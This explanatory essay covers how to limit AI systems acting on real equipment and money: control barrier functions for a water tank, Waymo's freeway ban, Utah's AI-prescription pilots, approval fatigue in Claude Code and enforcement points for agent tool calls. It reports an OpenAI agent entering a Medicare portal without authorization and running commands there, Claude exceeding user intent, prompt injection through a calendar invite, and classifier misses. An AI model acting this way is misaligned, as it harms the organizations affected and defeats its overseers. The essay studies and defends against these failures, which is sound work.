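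The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which was updated in February 2025. Part 1 is for manufacturers and Part 2 is for the companies that install robots (RoboticsTomorrow, *Updated ISO 10218*, 2025). The division makes sense because a robot arm arrives without a tool, and an arm that is harmless with a rubber gripper may be lethal with a blade. Part 1 therefore treats the robot as an incomplete machine.

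According to IDEC, which sells safety equipment, the new edition sorts robots into two classes by the arm's mass, maximum force and maximum speed. ANSI, the American standards institute, says the changes include a test for measuring the maximum force of Class I robots and requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety. Both changes suit machines that run on AI, because a measured maximum force holds whatever software drives the arm, provided that an intruder can't alter the settings behind it.

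RoboticsTomorrow reports that the new edition absorbs ISO/TS 15066, while ISO (2025) describes the two documents as complementary. Part 1 excludes military, police, medical and healthcare robots, and Part 2 excludes, among other things, places that the public can enter. The standard, written for trained workers in factories, would therefore not cover many of the robots that people hope to run with AI, such as household helpers.

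### A simple controller in reserve

An interlock can only stop a machine. The *Simplex* design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, lets a complicated controller do the work while a simple one stands ready to take over. Engineers verify the simple controller and the monitor that switches between the two, but they don't have to verify the complicated one. It works as follows:

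1. The complicated controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out the worst state the machine could reach before the next check.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from there, the command goes through.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over until the machine is well inside its limits again.

For the tank, the simple controller stops the pump. Suppose the monitor checks the level once a minute, and the pump takes up to two minutes to stop. In the worst case, the pump is running at full speed, nobody is drawing water, and the level passes the threshold just after a check. Three more minutes at 120 cubic metres an hour adds 6 cubic metres of water, which raises the level by 6 centimetres. If the monitor switches to the simple controller at 4.94 metres, the tank doesn't overflow. The monitor should return control at a lower level, say 4.5 metres, or the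 pump will keep starting and stopping.

Whether the language model in this arrangement is highly capable, faulty or malicious, the engineers have to verify only one comparison and one action, which is far easier than verifying the model.

But the design depends on having a simple controller that is safe. Stopping the pump is safe for a few hours, until the tank runs low. Stopping a car in the middle lane of a freeway may be more dangerous than driving on, and stopping an aircraft's engines in flight is not safe.

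### How fast the tank may fill

A Simplex monitor leaves the assistant alone until the last moment and then takes over completely. A *control barrier function* intervenes more gently. It measures the safety margin, *h*, which is positive when the system is inside its limit and zero at the limit. The system must always satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes and *α* is a positive number that the engineers choose. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it reaches zero. If it starts at *h*<sub>0</sub>, it can never fall below *h*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*αt*</sup>, which gets closer and closer to zero without reaching it.

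For the tank, *h* is 5 metres minus the water level. The margin shrinks as fast as the water rises, which is the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the area:

d*h*/d*t* = −(inflow − outflow)/area.

Putting this into the rule and rearranging gives

inflow ≤ outflow + *α* × area × *h*.

With the water at 4.5 metres, *h* is 0.5 metres. If the outflow is 20 cubic metres an hour and *α* is 0.1 per hour, the inflow may be at most 20 + 0.1 × 100 × 0.5 = 25 cubic metres an hour.

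| Water level (m) | Margin *h* (m) | Largest permitted inflow (m³/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 40 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 4.9 | 0.1 | 21 |
| 5.0 | 0 | 20 |

A small program between the assistant and the pump can apply this rule as a filter. If the assistant requests 60 cubic metres an hour when the level is 4.5 metres, the filter sends 25. If it requests 15, the filter passes the request on unchanged. An assistant that always requested the maximum would halve the remaining margin about every seven hours. From 4.5 metres, the level would rise to 4.75 after seven hours and about 4.88 after fourteen, but it would never reach 5.

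This closes the gap in the fixed range of speeds. No series of requests can overflow the tank, however cleverly the assistant chooses them, because the limit tightens as the water rises. The filter removes the overflowing states from the reachable set without anyone having to list the sequences that lead to them.

However, the rule protects only against the harm that *h* measures, so the assistant could still let the tank run dry. To keep the level above 1 metre, the manager would need another margin, the level minus 1 metre, which sets a minimum inflow in the same way. At 1.5 metres, the pump would have to deliver at least 20 − 0.1 × 100 × 0.5 = 15 cubic metres an hour.

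### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee is mathematically certain for an idealized tank, but for a real one it depends on how well the model matches the tank and how well the sensors and pump work.

The *model* is the equation for the tank, including the figure for the outflow. Suppose somebody closes a valve and the town's draw falls to 5 cubic metres an hour, while the filter still uses 20. If the assistant keeps requesting the maximum, the tank overflows in just under three hours. The manager could have the filter allow for zero outflow, which would permit an inflow of only 5 cubic metres an hour when the level is 4.5 metres. That is safe, but while the town draws 20, the level would settle no higher than 3 metres. A flow meter on the outlet avoids most of this loss.

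*Sensors* can have more serious failures than small errors. If the gauge may be wrong by 10 centimetres, the filter can treat a reading of 4.5 metres as 4.6 and permit 24 cubic metres an hour instead of 25. If the gauge sticks at 4.5 metres, the filter keeps permitting 25 cubic metres an hour, the true level rises by 5 centimetres an hour, and the tank overflows after ten hours. The float switch should therefore not share a sensor with the filter.

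The *actuator* must be strong and precise enough to carry out the filter's commands. If a second supply main that isn't connected to the filter pours in 30 cubic metres an hour, the inflow exceeds 25 even with the pump off, so no command can satisfy the rule. A pump that can't run below 40 percent of full speed also lacks precision, because it delivers either nothing or at least 48 cubic metres an hour. With *α* at 0.1 per hour, the filter would keep it off at night until the water fell to 2.2 metres. With *α* at 1 per hour, the pump could run until the water reached 4.72 metres, but people would have less time to react if something else went wrong.

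The proof also assumes that every command passes through the filter and that the assistant can't change *α*, the limit or the readings.

### Where a machine may run

A car has no single safety margin like the depth of a tank, so its makers also limit where and when it drives itself. A machine's *operating domain* is the stated places and conditions in which it may run on its own. California's rules for driverless cars mention geographic area, type of road, speed, weather and time of day.

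Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes a very broad operating domain for its robotaxis in the state. Within the approved area, they may drive on all types of road, including freeways, at any legal speed and at any hour. The main exclusion is widespread snow or ice on the road. If a car meets conditions outside its limits, it should be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", typically by stopping somewhere safe.

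The statement does not mention construction zones. In November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, effective 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the department found that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" by repeatedly entering places where people were working. Waymo had already accepted restrictions and made corrections after similar incidents in May.

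Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It emphasized that the incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. In the meantime, it plans to test on highways with a trained specialist in the car.

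The freeway ban is a much cruder limit than "stay out of construction zones", since it also keeps cars off every mile of freeway without roadworks. But it is far easier to enforce, because a car can follow it using a map and its own position, and anyone can see a violation. To obey the narrower rule, a car has to recognize a work zone from cones, signs and barriers that may have appeared an hour ago, and its ability to do this was in doubt.

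Waymo also publishes figures that seem to support the opposite conclusion. Over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, its cars were in 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same cities. That is 82 percent fewer, or an estimated 841 crashes avoided. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study of about 50 million miles that found a smaller but still large advantage, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers.

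The 82 percent figure doesn't settle the dispute about freeways, because the data for human drivers exclude freeways. A count of crashes also misses cases where a car drives past road workers without hitting anyone. The cars could be much safer than people on average and still be a serious danger to the small number of people who repair freeways. Because that danger occurs in a known kind of place, restricting the operating domain can address it while the cars keep running elsewhere.

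### AI in industrial control

Pumps, valves and power stations run on operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. In December 2025, CISA and its partners published guidance on using AI in these systems. They advise operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job, and to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

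The agencies give several reasons. Models can invent plausible but false information, may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing, and can become less accurate as the plant changes. When an AI system acts directly on equipment, a problem can grow before operators notice it. Operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run the plant by hand when the AI fails.

They therefore want every AI-enabled process to have a fallback to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds that trigger the switch. This resembles the Simplex design. They also suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses.

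The water utility goes further than this advice by letting a language model set the pump's speed directly. The filter and the float switch make this easier to justify, because they prevent floods without relying on the model. The guidance is also voluntary, so the utility doesn't have to follow it. An operator should still practise running the pump by hand, and the manager should decide in advance which fault, such as a gauge that hasn't moved for an hour, switches the assistant off.

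### Robots that run on language models

Some robots now use models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Alt and colleagues summarize several recent tests, which had mixed results. Some newer models can work in kitchens and bedrooms they have never seen, but models trained on large collections of robot data have also failed at unfamiliar handling tasks. Models that could identify a risk in the abstract failed to act safely when it arose in a concrete situation. On one benchmark, IS-Bench, requiring models to reason about safety before acting made them safer but substantially worse at their tasks.

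Trials with real robots also showed that misleading material in a robot's surroundings could defeat language-based safety measures. The effect persisted across different lighting, distances and angles. Alt and colleagues add that safety training on text has transferred poorly to models that also take in images.

These results strengthen the case for limits that don't depend on the model. If a robot arm can't exceed a certain force, it stays within that limit even when a stranger gives the orders. The limits have to work fast, though, because a robot corrects its movements many times a second and any check on those corrections must fit between one and the next. A person reviewing a payment, by contrast, may have minutes. Shutting down a fleet of robots is also slower than shutting down a program, because somebody may have to visit every warehouse, hospital and home.

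### Testing the limit at the motor

A manufacturer may claim that its robot never exceeds a speed limit, but buyers usually have no way to check. One proposal would make such claims reproducible by testing what happens at the *actuator boundary*, the last point at which a device can change a command before it reaches the motor. A prototype of such a device sits between the controller and the motor and enforces caps on speed, acceleration, force and position. The proposal has three parts:

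- A *safety contract*, in a form that software can read, states the limits and their units, the operating modes, what happens when the device stops the motor, and what evidence a test must produce.
- A *set of tests* sends the device permitted, excessive, damaged and random commands. The tests check whether the device enforces the caps and whether it ever freezes.
- An *evidence pack* records the exact version and settings of the device, the results, the number of freezes and the time each response took. Another laboratory can then repeat the tests and compare.

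For the utility's pump, the contract could state that the filter must send no more than 25 cubic metres an hour when the level is 4.5 metres and the outflow is 20. A tester would replace the gauges with simulated readings, send thousands of requests, and record what reaches the pump.

A safety limit needs a bound on the slowest response, which tests alone can't prove. The proposal reports the median response time and the times within which 95 and 99 percent of responses arrive. But if a controller sends 100 commands a second and 99 percent of the responses take less than 20 milliseconds, about one each second takes longer, and the figure doesn't show how much longer. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 2 centimetres in 20 milliseconds and 2 metres in 2 seconds.

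The prototype is at an early stage, and there is no evidence yet that it prevents accidents. A device that stops the robot too often would also tempt people to bypass it. Even a perfect result would not show that the limits are the right ones, because a robot can misjudge a scene and do harm while staying well within them.

### Where physical limits are easier to state

Physical limits have some advantages over limits on software. Cheap instruments can measure depth, speed and force. Physics also restricts how quickly a machine can cause problems. A pump of known size can't raise the water in a tank by a metre in a second, whereas a program can send a thousand emails in that time. An arm has a few joints, each with a fixed range, while a line of text sent to a command-line tool has a practically unlimited number of possible effects. A pump can't be copied like software, so a limit on its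 total flow is easier to enforce than a limit on the combined actions of software agents.

These advantages disappear when the danger depends on what the machine is touching, or why. Alt and colleagues observe that existing standards mostly aim to prevent collisions with dangerous force. That suits a car, which should avoid hitting anything, but a household robot has to touch things, and a force that is right for kneading dough could injure a baby. The researchers consider it an open problem to define which movements are safe for a robot in a kitchen with a child. Applying even a good definition would require recognizing the child, probably with another AI model that has faults of its own.

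Some physical harms involve no unusual force. A robot might hand a knife to a toddler, gently and at a safe speed. An automated laboratory might mix a poisonous compound while every motor stays within its limits. A rule against either of these is harder to state than the rule for invoice 2291, which only requires the supplier's account to match the one on file.

Whether a limit is physical or in software therefore matters less than whether a simple, independent instrument can detect the dangerous condition. A float can detect a full tank, and a program that compares two account numbers can detect a wrong payee. Neither a float nor a flow meter can detect the wrong chemical in the chlorine drum, so the manager needs a water-quality sensor as well as a limit on the dosing pump.

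## Human approval and the gradual widening of permissions

A gauge reading can't settle whether a £12,000 pump repair is worth the money. For decisions like this, the usual safeguard is to require a person's approval before the AI system acts. But "a person must approve it" is about as vague as "it can only answer questions", because it covers both an operator who taps "OK" on a phone at three in the morning and an engineer who goes to look at the pump first.

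### What an approval rule has to settle

The rule should specify who approves. That person needs enough knowledge to judge the action and enough authority to refuse it. An operator at the water utility can judge a pump speed, but the manager should decide whether to take on a new supplier.

It should also specify what the approver sees. IET EngX, the online community of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, recommends a short summary with the proposed action, the key inputs, the reason, what happens next and how to undo the action. An agent that writes the whole summary can slant it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar problem with a *classifier*, an AI model that approves or blocks Claude Code's commands in place of a person. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't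 talk it into a bad decision. A person usually needs some explanation, but the utility's program can take the payee, amount and order number from its own records and label the reason as the assistant's opinion.

How long an approver has to decide depends on the action. A payment can wait until morning, but a request to change a pump's speed may be useless after an hour. The approval should lapse if the details change, because a manager who agreed to a £12,000 repair hasn't agreed to pay £15,000 for it.

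An approval system also needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers. If silence counts as consent, the system gives people a chance to object but doesn't require their approval. For a payment, the safe default is refusal. Claude Code stops and asks the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, and shuts down if it has no way to ask anyone. Refusal isn't enough for a pump that is already running, which also needs a default speed that is safe until somebody responds.

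The last item is *which acts always need approval*. IET EngX suggests requiring it for new types of action, valuable or regulated ones, and large batches such as bulk messages and deletions. Utah sets stricter rules in its pilot with the company Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI must pass a patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. Most of these triggers work only if the AI detects the problem. A rule that sends every new payee to the manager is more dependable, because ordinary software can recognize a new payee.

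### Before, afterwards or by sample

*Approval before each act* can prevent a mistake, but it takes someone's time for every action. *Review afterwards* lets the AI system act without waiting, but it can stop only later actions, not the one under review. If reviews are weekly, a fault may continue for a week. Review afterwards therefore suits actions that people can reverse.

*Sampled review* checks only some of the actions. If a reviewer looks at a random 10 percent, each mistake has a 90 percent chance of being missed, and the chance that ten mistakes are all missed is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 percent. A recurring fault is easier to find, because once it has caused 29 mistakes, the chance that at least one is in the sample has reached 95 percent. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to notice that a system has become unreliable, but it gives little protection to any particular patient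 or supplier.

### The Utah acne pilot

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test an AI product. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a one-year pilot in which its AI issues new prescriptions for acne. The company says Utah is the first US state to authorize this. An adult in Utah fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. In 10 to 15 minutes, the AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

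ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI can only select from treatments approved in advance, all of them applied to the skin, and that the pilot excludes severe acne. This "answers from a list" design rules out the worst prescriptions however badly the AI performs, but a list of acne treatments doesn't help a patient whose spots are not acne.

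Oversight loosens in three stages, though the details differ between ASCO AI in Oncology's account and ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company's blog post.

| Stage | Patients | Review, according to ABC News | Review, according to ASCO AI in Oncology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription beforehand | One physician approves every prescription beforehand |
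| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | A physician reviews cases afterwards, daily |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10 percent each month, plus every escalation or side effect | Physicians review a sample each week |

ABC News also reports that, before moving to the next stage, the AI must reach 95 percent agreement with physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

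Nolla's AI cannot widen its own permissions. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company may use the waiver only for services in its written proposal, and all parties must sign any change. The company's terms of service also may not disclaim liability for harm that the AI's output causes.

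### What 100 cases can show

Suppose each prescription has the same probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest error rate that a perfect record leaves plausible, statisticians commonly set this equal to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

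For 100 cases, *p* is 2.95 percent, so even if physicians found nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions, the AI could still be making mistakes in about 3 percent of cases.

| Cases without an error | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) | Chance of seeing at least one error if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
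| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

If the treatment caused a serious reaction in one patient in 1,000, the first stage would miss it nine times out of ten. If Nolla issues only 100 prescriptions in a month, the 10 percent sample is ten cases, so the top row applies and reviewers can learn very little from it. The precision depends on the number of cases reviewed and hardly at all on the percentage.

The 95 percent target, which allows five disagreements in 100 cases, is also an imprecise test. An AI that physicians would agree with 92 percent of the time in the long run would pass about 18 percent of the time by luck. One with a long-run rate of 96 percent, roughly what Nolla says its AI has achieved, would fail 21 percent of the time. This may be acceptable for acne creams, since most mistakes will be minor. Legion has to supply more evidence for its psychiatric renewals. It needs more than 98 percent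 agreement in the first 250 cases and more than 99 percent in the next 1,000.

Disagreement with the AI doesn't always mean that the AI is wrong, however. In Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs, clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, according to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. The agreement rate also depends on how it is counted. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals that the AI recommended in the first five months. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97 percent of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Doctronic would miss Nolla's 95 percent target on the first figure and meet it on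 the second. A pilot therefore has to define agreement before it begins, so that the company can't choose the more flattering figure afterwards.

### Approval fatigue

All these figures hold only if the reviewers pay attention. The best data on whether they do come from programmers. By default, Claude Code used to ask users before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic first reported that they accepted 93 percent of these requests, and later gave the figure as 97 percent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These high rates don't prove that users were careless, because most commands are harmless.

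In an experiment described in the same article, a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment and replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused only six that the classifier let through, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

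Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and an operator spending an employer's money may check more carefully. A clearly dangerous command is also an easy case for a classifier. On 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than a user wanted, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17 percent. In the cases it missed, it usually recognized the danger but accepted a vague remark, such as "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), as consent to something drastic. The checking models in the authorization-scope experiments likewise did badly when nobody had stated the limits. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

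Many users turn off some or all approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. These choices also widen the agent's permissions, but users make them out of annoyance, not because they have evidence that the agent is reliable.

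*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, another Anthropic study, found that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users but also interrupt more often. They seem to switch from approving each step to watching the work. That can be a sensible way to supervise a program that edits files for 45 minutes, but it doesn't work for a payment that takes a second, because the user has no time to interrupt.

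Fatigue also makes the evidence from a staged pilot unreliable, because the physicians' approvals both protect patients and measure the AI's accuracy. Suppose the AI is wrong in 20 percent of cases and its reviewers notice only 13.6 percent of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did. They will object to about 2.7 percent of the prescriptions (0.2 × 13.6), and the AI will easily pass the 95 percent target. Utah's physicians are clearly more attentive than that, since Doctronic's reviewers questioned 9 percent of renewals. A pilot could estimate how many mistakes reviewers miss by planting wrong prescriptions among the real ones. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted mistakes and find four real ones, the best estimate is that there were five real mistakes in total. Asking physicians to choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice would also help.

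### Schulman's leash

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has proposed a much more demanding kind of approval. In his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, he assumes that AI systems basically do what people intend. Even so, he expects them to outperform people at nearly every job, and he expects companies, and perhaps armies and governments, to have strong reasons to let them make the decisions.

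Schulman proposes a "leash" that requires the AI to ask a person for approval before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing someone. The person must understand the reasons for the action and its pros and cons, not just press "OK". The AI might have to teach them the background first and even quiz them. Schulman thinks developers could start now, since an assistant that asks before spending money or sharing a password would also protect its user against fraud.

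He calls the idea "deeply flawed in its own ways". The leash would slow everything down, so there would be a lot of pressure to remove it. He thinks the involvement of regulators is a more serious flaw, because every profession could lobby them to stop AI from doing its work, and much of the benefit of AI could be lost. He compares this to the New York subway, which still has conductors because, he says, their union lobbied for them.

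The quiz can show that a person has understood the AI's explanation, but not that the explanation is true, a problem Schulman doesn't mention. The persuasion experiments give little reason to trust readers to notice when it is false, so somebody other than the AI would have to supply some of the facts. The leash offers little protection against a model that doesn't do what people intend, because the model enforces it on itself. This is consistent with Schulman's aim, which is to stop people from gradually handing over control to systems that work well.

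### Fewer requests

If each approval requires an explanation and a quiz that together take 20 minutes, one person can approve 24 actions in an eight-hour day. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of ordinary permission requests a day. This approval process is therefore practical only for a small, carefully chosen set of actions.

Some of Anthropic's data suggest that requesting approval more selectively would also make people more attentive. Users rejected only 3 percent of requests to approve individual actions, but 39 percent of the plans Claude presented. This doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger in plans, because they may have preferred a different approach. The decline from 17 to 5 percent over a session is better evidence that frequent requests make people careless. But 17 percent is a very poor result for people who have barely started. Fewer requests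 will help only if each one also makes the consequences plain and takes more than a click to approve.

Asking less often also lets more actions go ahead unreviewed, which is safe only if other limits already make those actions acceptable. The rule for invoice 2291 is one such limit, covering a single payment. The manager already approved the purchase when ordering the chlorine, so a second request at payment would add little and would encourage the manager to click "OK" out of habit. The manager can still require approval for new payees, changes to the daily limit and anything the rules don't cover.

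### When to widen permissions

An AI system's permissions tend to widen over time. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* quotes the health law professor Michelle Mello, who warns that people who approve one use of AI quickly end up allowing far more than they had envisioned. Doctronic already hopes to add drugs to its list once its system has proved safe.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. They argued that every refill requires clinical reassessment and that patients could otherwise stay on unsuitable drugs for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a good reason to let the first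 phase continue, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later phases, in which the AI renews prescriptions before anyone checks them. The state has since arranged for outsiders to validate the company's data, and one drug has come off the list, which narrows the AI's permissions.

These cases suggest some criteria for the water utility's manager, who is considering whether to let the assistant pay a wider range of invoices without approval:

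- *The evidence should come from the same kind of action.* Five hundred correct payments to known suppliers say little about how the assistant would deal with strangers.
- *The count should restart when the system changes.* Doctronic's physicians found 31 percent of the AI's refusals overcautious, and the company says it can tune the system to approve more. The earlier cases would then describe a system that no longer exists.
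- *Somebody independent should judge the results.* Doctronic's own physicians produced its early figures. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, an analysis in the journal JAMA Health Forum also called for independent evaluation.
- *The trial should include attacks.* About three months into the Doctronic pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but outside testers had found potential weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledges. Ordinary cases don't reveal these. Nor do they reveal much about a system that can tell when it is on trial and behaves better then.
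- *The manager should decide in advance what will narrow the permission again.* One payment to a wrong account, for instance, could bring back approval for every payment.

The number of cases should depend on how much harm one mistake could do. If the manager will accept no more than one wrong payment in 1,000, the assistant needs about 3,000 payments without an error. At 60 invoices a month, that would take more than four years, and the vendor will probably replace the model several times by then. For mistakes that are rare but expensive, the manager would do better to lower the maximum payment than to wait for a long enough record.

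## Where a limit is enforced and what can be proved about it

A maximum payment protects the utility only if something stops the assistant from exceeding it. The *enforcement point* is the component outside the model that checks an action before it takes effect and can block it. For the assistant's payments, this is the program that forwards requests to the bank. The manager has to decide where to put each check and would like some proof that it works.

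### Complete mediation

Since the 1970s, security engineers have followed a rule called *complete mediation*, which requires every action to pass a check for authority, even during start-up, maintenance or recovery from a crash. Knight Capital broke this rule by limiting the prices of individual orders but exempting orders that arrived before the market opened.

The system must also be unable to alter or bypass the check. If the assistant can edit the list of approved payees, restart the payment program with different settings, or log in to the bank by another route, the check does not limit its payments.

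Finally, the check should be small enough for someone to read line by line, because normal use reveals only some of its mistakes. A supplier will complain if the payment program wrongly refuses an invoice, but a mistake that would let the program pay a stranger may go unnoticed for years. It is therefore safer to refuse anything that no rule allows.

Checking every action takes time. Surapani and colleagues estimate that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a session. Looking up a permission takes microseconds, but a check that considers the task and the origin of the data may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds per check, checking 200 calls would add 40 seconds.

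Programmers can save time by storing the results of earlier checks, but these go out of date. If the manager removes a supplier at noon, a program that relies on a result from eleven o'clock will still pay that supplier. Programmers can also give familiar, low-risk calls a quick check and the rest a full one. Attackers would then try to make dangerous calls look familiar, or send so many borderline calls that the full check can't keep up.

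### Why a prompt is not a check

An instruction such as "never pay new suppliers" makes a forbidden payment request less likely, but the model's output also depends on the rest of the text it is given. If that text includes an email from a stranger, the email can make the request more likely again.

Clear instructions work well most of the time. Yang, Zhou and colleagues' coding agents had no failures in 384 runs once they were told their exact limits, but even with that record, a failure rate of 0.8 percent is still plausible.

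An attacker can also keep trying. If 3 percent of malicious emails get past the instructions and each attempt is independent, sending 100 emails gives a 95 percent chance of at least one success. A program that compares two account numbers gives the same answer every time. Surapani and colleagues therefore want an independent control that can refuse or change a call, and they don't count prompts or training as one.

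A second AI model that reviews requests, like Claude Code's classifier, can be out of the agent's reach, but it still makes mistakes that are hard to predict.

### Six places for the check

The same review compares six places where developers can put an enforcement point.

| Where the check is | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The tool and the details of each proposed call | Calls that reach the tool by another route |
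| In the program that runs the agent | The task, earlier steps and calls by other agents in the same program | Agents that run in other programs |
| Around a single tool | Details such as the recipient and the amount | The reason for the call, and hidden side effects of the tool |
| At a gateway in front of several services | The service, the operation and the access token | The user's task, and whether outside text prompted the call |
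| In the operating system, as a sandbox | Files, network connections and running programs | Whether the user wanted a permitted message sent |
| In the service that receives the request | The operation and the account or file it affects | Often, everything about the requester except the credential |

A check near the model can use more information about the task than a check near the resource, but it is easier to bypass.

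Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with the calendar invitation that asks for a user's salary details to be sent to an outside address. A guard beside the model could block the email because of the address. But it couldn't detect that the request came from the invitation unless another component passed on that information, and it wouldn't run if a second agent called the email tool directly. A check around the email tool could ban outside recipients, but couldn't distinguish this email from one the user had requested. A gateway would receive a valid token and an outside address, so it would have to refuse all such emails or allow this one. Only the program that runs the agent has the history needed to refuse this email and allow those the user requested. If a message bypasses that program, only the mail service can stop it.

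They conclude that developers should combine several checks, but the manager doesn't need all six for every action. The rule for invoice 2291 compares a few values with the utility's own records, so a check around the payment tool is enough to apply it. The bank should separately enforce the daily limit, in case somebody finds a way around the payment program. Only the payment program should be able to read the bank password, so that the assistant has no other way to pay.

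A check can also become outdated when a tool changes. Suppose the manager allows a "look up supplier" tool, and an update makes it create a new record whenever it finds no match. The tool's name and description haven't changed, so a check based on them would let the assistant add suppliers. Surapani and colleagues recommend tying approval to a specific version of a tool and reviewing the rules when the tool changes.

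Some commercial systems already check every call an agent makes. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, sends each call through Amazon's permission system, which checks the action and the resource but has no record of the user's task. No standard yet requires all agent systems to have an independent check on every call.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June,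 Australian time, it retrieved public and non-public data from Medicare's statistics portal.

OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

Some researchers doubt that this was a hack. Martin (2026) reports in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that archived versions of the site's own code pointed to an address that required no login. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether this was a hack "in the normal sense of the term". The open address might explain how the agent got in, but it doesn't by itself explain how it could create a file on the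 server. When the article appeared in September, neither side had released the agent's logs.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) accepts that its models accessed government websites without authorization. Accounts of the method differ, but in each of them the last check between the agent and the data belonged to Services Australia, and it failed. An agent that researches medical spending mostly needs to read published pages. If OpenAI had restricted the agent to those pages on its own network, the restriction would have applied even when a website was badly configured.

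The records of the agent's activity didn't prevent the breach either. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, almost three months after the breach.

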